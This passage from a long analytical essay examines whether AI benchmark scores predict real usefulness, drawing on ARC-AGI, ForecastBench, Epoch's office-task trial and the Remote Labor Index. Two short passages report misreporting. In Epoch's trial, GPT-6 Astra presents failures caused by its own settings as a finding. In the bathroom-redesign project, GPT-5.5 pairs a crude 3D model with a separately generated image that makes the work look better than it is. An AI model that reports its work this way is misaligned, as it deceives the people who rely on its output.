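The spread of ability in the sample also matters, for the same reason as in hiring. Suppose an index correlates 0.9 with a new test across all models, from tiny old ones to the latest. Among the leading models, whose index values are a quarter as spread out, the correlation would be about 0.46 if nothing else changed. The index would order 86 per cent of pairs correctly in the full sample but about 65 per cent among the leaders. A large common factor across all AI models is therefore weak evidence that an index can pick the best of the top five.

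### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid dependence on the sample by rating the questions themselves. They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to "5+". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Length matters because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

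The language model GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of the questions and discussed their disagreements. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

The levels are meant to have a fixed meaning. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can answer a level-2 question, one in 100 a level-3 question and one in 1,000 a level-4 question. But Zhou and colleagues have not calibrated the scales on real people, and one of their examples fits badly. They suggest the Sally–Anne task may be level 4 for understanding minds. Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Most five-year-olds get it right. The ratings may still put questions in a useful order, but the exact levels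 deserve little weight.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers took the questions that demanded at least as much on that scale as on any other, and found the level of demand at which the model succeeded half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower that percentage to below 40, but the ability estimate would stay at 4.3.

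This is the idea behind item response theory, except that difficulty no longer comes from other models' results, so an assessor can rate a question that no model has attempted.

These profiles explain some puzzling scores. A small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but 13.3 per cent on the harder half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. People describe both as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands levels 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while the harder OlymMATH questions demand about 4 and sometimes 5. The model scored 59.1 per cent on GPQA, which demands less reasoning than even the easier half of OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge.

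Zhou and colleagues also checked the construct validity of the 20 benchmarks. A good test of an ability should place a wide range of demands on that ability and low demands on everything else. None of the 20 met both conditions. Questions from a civil service examination, for instance, were supposed to test logical reasoning, but the demands that varied widely enough were for knowledge of applied and social science. An assessor who relied on the benchmark's label could easily misjudge which new problems a model would handle.

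### Familiar tasks, new tasks and new benchmarks

The researchers tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, whose overall scores ran from 10 to 84 per cent. For each model they trained a simple program to turn a question's 19 ratings into a probability that the model would answer correctly. They compared these programs with two other predictors that used the text of the question. One was a small Llama model trained to predict success, and the other used the average meaning of the question's words.

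In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question. The figures below are averages that give more weight to the stronger models.

| What the program had to predict | 19 ratings | Trained Llama model | Average word meaning |
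|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the trained Llama model at telling successes from failures, but once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training took four seconds instead of 300 hours. On unfamiliar material, the ratings were better than the Llama model. The program that used word meanings did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, presumably because it had learned which topics went with success in the old benchmarks and those associations no longer held.

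The ratings also gave more realistic probabilities than the trained Llama model, even on familiar tasks, where they were off by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 4 for Llama. On new benchmarks, they were off by about 4 points, compared with 12. Realistic probabilities matter to anyone deciding whether to give a question to a model or a person.

Predictions held up better for some kinds of model than for others. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which left too few failures at the top of the scales to learn from, and say the scales need higher levels. The strongest current models are far more capable than o1, which dates from 2024, so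 predictions based on the same battery would probably be even less accurate for them.

Publicity for the study makes stronger claims. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations involved, claims about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting performance on new tasks. That number appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which is neither an accuracy nor a result for new tasks. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a profile that can predict performance on "any tasks", but the study covered only text questions with clear right answers. The researchers left out tasks that need long answers or have several valid ones, and dropped about 12 per cent of the remaining questions because two AI graders did not clearly agree on them. A task such as running an office for a week differs much more from the training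 data than another benchmark of exam questions does.

Even so, the result counts against the measurement objection. Models do fail at unexpected tasks. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a review by one of the study's co-authors, mentions systems that handle advanced mathematics but struggle with a long game of Pokémon. But if such failures were typical, ratings based on what people find demanding would not predict success on benchmarks that the program had never seen.

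The method needs the text of a question to make a prediction, so somebody must already have thought of the problem. But an assessor can measure the ability profile earlier. If she expects future questions to demand moderate logic and little specialist knowledge, she can estimate a success rate from the profile without having any of the questions. She is then guessing a problem distribution, as Wolpert's work requires, but she can describe it by what the problems demand instead of listing them. Her estimate will be poor if the problems need an ability that the 18 rubrics leave out, such as finding one's way around a building.

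### Rankings that change with the scene

Predicting which of several similar systems will do best can be hard even when the task stays the same. In *A Methodology to Evaluate Strategies Predicting Rankings on Unseen Domains*, Piérard, Deliège and colleagues (2025) compared 40 methods for picking out moving objects in a video. They ranked the methods on each of 53 videos, including some with snowstorms, night scenes or shaky cameras, and checked how well the ranking on one video predicted the ranking on another.

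On average, the ranking of methods on one video put two methods in the right order for another video about 62.5 per cent of the time. This is about as accurate as choosing between two job applicants by their ability scores. For some pairs of videos the rankings were negatively correlated, so using the first to choose a method for the second would have been worse than choosing at random.

Knowing the new video's category helped, because the safest predictions mostly came from other videos in the same category, such as other night scenes. When Piérard and colleagues compared several ways of combining old results, averaging each method's rank within the category usually worked best, but they concluded that the problem was far from solved. A method's score can fail to carry over to a new video even when only the weather or the camera has changed. The 40 methods are specialised programs for one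 job, so their results don't show how well anyone could rank general-purpose models.

Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, which is about software that finds damaged buildings after earthquakes, storms and floods. They head one passage "The impossibility of predicting performance on a new dataset". But their main evidence includes the video study, which shares two authors with theirs, and its figure of 62.5 per cent is better than chance. "Difficulty", the word they use in the passage itself, is therefore more accurate. Their practical advice doesn't depend on prediction being impossible. They suggest that users may need several methods and should choose among them by location, for example by finding out what type of housing is typical in a region at high risk of earthquakes.

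## Tests made of problems that neither the system nor its developer has seen

To test how a system handles unfamiliar problems, the problems must be unfamiliar to its developers too, because developers can prepare a system for anything they expect. Some test designers therefore keep their problems secret, while others ask about events that haven't happened yet.

### Chollet's case against measuring skill

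In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that a high score on a known task is weak evidence of general capability, because developers can produce that skill with training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program may owe all its skill to its programmers. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead.

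Chollet also distinguishes problems that are new to the system from problems that are new to its developer. In the 1960s, Evans wrote a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. The program had not been given those puzzles before, but Evans knew how they worked and had written a method for solving them into the program, so in Chollet's view the developer had solved the test. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalization" for the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

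| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tasks with nothing uncertain in them | Playing noughts and crosses by checking every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a known task | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations within one field | Making coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
| Extreme | New tasks that share only abstract features with old ones | Human beings |

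The argument from unforeseen uses needs at least broad generalization. In 2019 Chollet doubted that any AI system had reached it.

His formula for intelligence is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- The average covers a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value that the assessor puts on reaching it.
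- C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. A system that often fails to reach the level loses credit, because the probabilities then add up to less than 1.
- GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing if someone has only the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles the training examples.
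- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
- E, for experience, is the amount of relevant new information that the system received during training, relative to the length of the solution.

Suppose two systems always learn a task to the same level, and the generalization difficulty is 0.4 and the priors are 0.1 for both. The first needs experience of 0.4, so its fraction is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8. The second needs experience of 0.9, so its fraction is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.4, and it earns half as much credit for the same skill.

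Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, they depend on the lengths of the shortest possible programs. The assessor must also choose the scope and the values ω. Chollet acknowledges that these choices are subjective, and he would give no weight to tasks that are irrelevant to human life.

### From coloured grids to games without instructions

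Chollet published a practical test alongside the formula, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One of these puzzles would look like this if its grids had only one row.

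| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | Red in square 2, blue in square 7 | Red in square 6, blue in square 7 |
| Second example | Red in square 9, blue in square 3 | Red in square 4, blue in square 3 |
| Test | Red in square 1, blue in square 9 | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be "move red four squares to the right". The second example rules that out but fits "move red towards blue until they touch", so the answer is red in square 8. The real grids have up to 900 squares and ten colours, and the solver must get every square right.

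The puzzles use no words or cultural symbols. They assume only ideas that Chollet considers close to innate, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 secret. ARC limits experience and priors by design, but it scores a system by the share of puzzles it solves and does not calculate the formula.

Two people who tried the secret puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Machines did much worse for years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5 per cent with a model that kept training on each puzzle's examples during the test. That December OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7 per cent,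 and 87.5 per cent with far more computing.

The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but the rules involve more steps, and a puzzle takes people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The foundation kept only puzzles that at least two untrained people had solved, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

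score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)²

"Human actions" is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a system understood nothing, but at launch even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got only 0.5 per cent.

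They did not stay low for long. The model scores from July 2026 onwards in the table below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Contest winner | 53.5% | – | – |
| 2025 | Contest winner | – | 24% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
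| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Contest scores have risen too, though they aren't directly comparable with those of the big commercial models, because contest entries run offline with little computing power. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won this year's ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 per cent, and that the best entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56 per cent.

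GPT-6's result depended on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent when the model could carry forward only its own written notes from turn to turn. The score was 99.9 per cent when the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning. With its hidden reasoning preserved, GPT-6 at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

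It cost much more per game than the human testers did. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $340 a game, and the 62.7 per cent run cost about $475 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts on the ARC tests, found that AI systems with similar accuracy could also differ more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency.

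### Why secret puzzles stop being new

A developer can prepare for a secret test without seeing it. A model can generate thousands of puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The secret puzzles will then closely resemble many that the model has trained on. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good test should avoid tasks for which people can generate new data at will, but the grid puzzles turned out to be such tasks.

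The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models had trained on a lot of ARC-like material, whether or not their developers intended it. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This shows that Gemini 3 had learned ARC data well, but it could have done so without Google training it to pass the test, since the public puzzles have been online since 2019.

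For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published 25 games, kept 110 hidden, and deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones. The designers treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two programs that each solved one.

Early trials showed why keeping games hidden mattered. Outside researchers who had seen a few public games wrote software to help models play. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. By late July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a specially built system that scored 100 per cent on the public games at a cost of $2,986. The best official score on hidden games was then about 30 per cent. The public games are easier, so preparation explains only part of that difference.

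Hiding the games doesn't stop a company from training its models on similar games it invents. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in about six months. Models may have become much better at exploring unfamiliar games, or they may have been trained on many similar ones, and an assessor can't tell from the final score how much each contributed. A model's score on the day an unfamiliar kind of test is released is better evidence, because nobody has had time to prepare for it.

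### Questions whose answers do not exist yet

The answers to a forecasting test can't leak beforehand because the events haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, in which AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. Each forecast receives a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

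"Dataset" questions come from templates applied to regularly updated figures, such as share prices. "Market" questions come from sites where people bet on events or post probabilities for them. When the benchmark began in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that their lead had shrunk to 0.017 points by spring 2026 and projected that models would catch up around November.

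Models caught up sooner, at least on ForecastBench. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which combines several models and searches for recent information, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

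The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024 and answered none of the questions that the latest models answered, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set was. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute itself warns that its estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

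Another problem is that forecasters can copy the market price, which ForecastBench shows them on market questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalysed the results of 527 forecasters. Among those with enough data to test, 442 did worse than they would have done by repeating the price, and none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A tie between Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median on market questions is therefore weak evidence that the system has good judgement of its own.

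In the best recent comparison, people and machines answered the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes this contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places. So the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the professionals on questions of this kind.

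A question can be a familiar kind of problem even when its answer is unknown. A system trained on thousands of share prices has had plenty of practice for a question about next month's price. Many ForecastBench questions therefore test what Chollet calls local generalization.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks how well the skill carries over to other kinds of forecast. About a year earlier, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasters also still underestimate AI. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did.

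### Whether the scores predict anything useful

Somebody still has to choose the hidden problems. The ARC designers pick games that have fixed rules and a definite goal, and that untrained people can finish in about 20 minutes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test like this may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The foundation partly agrees, saying that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that GPT-6 is AGI.

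Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that such tests fail to predict what users care about. They compared models' scores on the first two ARC tests with LMArena, a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer, and with practical tasks such as picking out names in a text. A model that did better on ARC often did no better on the other measures. Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that a benchmark's makers should measure how well it predicts success on real tasks, so this criticism is serious by his own standards. The foundation's main evidence for such a link is that ARC-AGI-1 scores jumped when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, before coding agents became widely useful. This is a single case that the test's makers chose afterwards.

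Dhar and colleagues propose dropping the idea of intelligence and measuring breadth directly, as a model's expected score over a distribution of problems. They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play sports. The first prepares a robot for handball, badminton and polo, and it copes with all three. The second prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports have conflicting requirements.

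The first engineer succeeds because polo was on the list. If the robot had faced ice hockey instead, its average over three other sports would have been reassuring only if those sports resembled ice hockey. Dhar and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee that covers unseen tasks only if they are drawn from the same distribution as the tested ones. Their suggestion that testers add new tasks as they emerge is sensible, but an assessor who has to decide today can't sample tasks that nobody has thought of.

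ARC's weak correlation with LMArena is also limited evidence against it, because users' preferences depend partly on knowledge and style, which ARC deliberately excludes. Someone who needs a model to summarise reports should test it on reports, as Dhar and colleagues recommend. But their average has the weakness that Chollet identified in 2019, because developers who know the tasks can prepare a system to score highly on each of them. Hidden, unfamiliar problems help guard against this. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 and 7.8 per cent on games that untrained people could finish. That result supports Dhar and colleagues' doubts about puzzle scores, but it was found only because somebody had built a test unlike the existing ones.

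## Where test scores and later usefulness differ

Most people who pay for an AI model want it to do some work, so a test score helps them only if it indicates how well the model will do that work. Scores can mislead in either direction. A model may do well on a test and then write reports that a manager has to redo, or it may do badly until somebody finds a better way to use it.

### What a fixed set of tasks can represent

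In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no fixed dataset can represent general ability in vision or language. Any dataset is finite and reflects its makers' choices, and they argue that enlarging it wouldn't solve this. They compare the benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of general ability to a museum in a 1974 children's book about the Muppet Grover. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but it has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

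Their main examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests. ImageNet's makers took its categories from 12 branches of an existing database of English words, such as fish, tools and furniture. About 45 per cent of the photographs came from the United States and 1 per cent from China. GLUE's makers asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and cut them to nine, largely for practical reasons such as licensing. All nine tasks involve classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's harder successor in 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

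A test can be informative without including every task, just as a pollster can learn about millions of voters from a thousand of them. But the pollster knows who the voters are and can pick people at random. There was no list of everything people do with language, and GLUE used the tasks that were available, so nobody could calculate how far off its scores would be for other tasks.

Researchers can still check afterwards whether test scores predicted usefulness, and for ImageNet the results were mixed. In 2019 Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le took 16 networks and trained them further on 12 other collections of images, including food, pets and aircraft. Networks with higher ImageNet scores nearly always did better, with a correlation of 0.96. The same year, Andrei Barbu and colleagues collected photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unusual rooms, and the accuracy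 of leading networks fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. ImageNet was therefore good for ranking networks on similar photographs but bad for predicting how often a network would be right in a real home. Raji and colleagues' criticism applies more to predicting accuracy than to ranking networks.

How useful a given accuracy is also depends on the task. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80 per cent accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want at least 99 per cent.

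Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how common such problems are. They searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences up to 2024 and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine specialists then answered 21 questions about each paper, mostly about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

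| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Offers some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Picks at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". The low figure for statistics is a serious weakness, because on a test of 200 questions, the choice of questions can shift a score of 80 per cent by five points either way by chance. Borrowed questions can also produce misleading scores. Examiners who ban calculators in a mathematics exam choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on their questions is weak evidence of how well it would handle awkward numbers.

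When two of the specialists read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues reviewed what benchmark makers had written about their tests but did not check whether the scores predicted anything. A flawed test can still be useful, as Zhou and colleagues showed when they used imperfect benchmarks to predict success on unfamiliar ones.

### Epoch's test of its own office work

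A more direct check is to give models work that somebody would otherwise pay a person to do. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI, the group behind the Capabilities Index, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe the October results. They graded each piece of work against the requirements an employee would have to meet, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

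Some of the mistakes showed poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to copy but still produced a cluttered chart.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on Epoch's index, where Fable 5.2 had scored 174 (*The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). But on Epoch's own tasks Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model scored several points higher on the index than its earlier one but did no better on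 the tasks.

An average gap of 17 points across the October round's 11 tasks totals 187 points, which three or four unlucky tasks could account for but one could not. Epoch's requirements also reflect how one small research group likes things done. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. No model met the standard on any task partly because Epoch had removed tasks that models could already do.

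Other tests of work rank the same models differently. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. They also found the model bad at software engineering. Lee had already reported a similar pattern in the model's predecessor in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch's index but 164 on the software part, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone choosing a model for programming would have learned more from the separate scores than from the total.

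The marking method can also change how models rank. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often than Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus scored slightly higher in head-to-head comparisons, with 1,800 points to 1,785.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. An AI's score is the share of projects on which human judges rate its work at least as good as what a professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5 per cent (6 projects) when the index was released in October 2025, and that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent less than eight months later. By November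 2026, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent (about 99 projects), according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

An all-or-nothing score can rise this fast without an equally large change in ability. Suppose that every project has ten requirements, that a client accepts only work that meets all ten, and that success on one requirement doesn't affect the others. A model that meets each requirement 69 per cent of the time would complete about 2.5 per cent of the projects. A model that meets each one 91.5 per cent of the time would complete about 41 per cent. For the same reason, a model can meet most of Epoch's requirements without finishing a single task to Epoch's standard.

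Some of the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent came from better tools and larger budgets rather than better models. For the later tests, the Center for AI Safety let the models use more than 30 professional programs and spend up to 24 hours on a project. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. Customers can use tools like these too, so it makes sense to include them in the tests.

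Human judging is expensive, so the center also built an AI judge, adjusted it until its overall pass rate on earlier models matched the human judges', and then tried it on two newer models.

| Models | Passed by human judges | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, but it passed more than twice as many projects as human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude, and GPT-5.5 had made the attractive picture separately with an image generator. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at it, which AI agents are still poor at. So a grading method that worked on old AI models can fail on new ones,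 even when the projects stay the same.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI can observe its agents doing work that its own researchers need. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents finished research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. But agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, so the 46 per cent figure would have been a poor guide to either job.

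The tasks in this study are not a random sample, because the researchers decide what to give the agents. If they learn which jobs agents are good at and assign more of those, the success rate goes up even if the models don't change. It may go down if they assign more ambitious jobs. The time bands are also estimates. The success rate also leaves out cost. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

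Within a field such as coding, the time a person needs for a task is a useful guide to whether a model will succeed at it, but it is a poor guide across different kinds of work. Longer tasks were harder for OpenAI's agents. On the Remote Labor Index, however, models did no worse on long projects than on short ones. They took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

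### Abilities that people find after release

Tests can also underestimate a model's ability. The best-known case involves *chain-of-thought prompting*, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A language model produces text a little at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of its input. If it has to answer a sum immediately, it has nowhere to keep intermediate results, but writing them down lets it use them in the next step.

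In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues tested a commercially available OpenAI model on a set of arithmetic word problems. It got 17.7 per cent right, and 78.7 per cent when they added the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. They had not retrained the model, so it was already capable of the higher score. The lower score accurately measured how the model performed when asked for the answer directly, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for the limit of what the model could do.

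Other improvements of this kind include giving a model a web browser, or having it write several answers and pick the best. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they looked at improved benchmark scores by as much as using more than five times the computing power in training would have, and some by as much as using more than 20 times. The improvements usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. But the gains applied to particular benchmarks, and a technique that helps with arithmetic may do nothing for translation.

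In 2026, OpenAI found that two settings raised GPT-5.6's score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from turn to turn, and the other condensed the record of a long session so that the model could continue. Much of the model's apparent weakness in reasoning was due to forgetting, as with GPT-6 on the same games.

Assessors can't find a model's limit just by turning every setting up. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 at maximum effort cost an average of $44.70 a task on the programming test FrontierCode 2.0 and scored lower than at the next setting down. At a more modest setting, it averaged $6.72 a task.

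Success on a test is stronger evidence about a model's capabilities than failure. A model that solves a problem it could not have memorised has the capability, at least under those conditions, but a model that fails may soon succeed if somebody finds a better method. Models may therefore turn out to have useful capabilities that nobody foresaw, but the safety tests a developer runs before release may also miss dangerous ones.

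### A conjecture and a broken signature scheme

In October 2026 an AI system settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question in theoretical computer science that Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. If some solution satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because a program can guess one value and follow the rules from there. Khot conjectured that if the best solution breaks even a few rules, and each unknown has enough possible values, then finding a solution that satisfies even a small fraction of the rules is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

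The conjecture matters because it sets limits for many practical problems. Suppose a manager wants to divide her staff into two teams and separate as many feuding pairs as possible. A fast method from the 1990s guarantees 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. Khot and others had shown that, if the conjecture was true, guaranteeing a higher percentage would be NP-hard.

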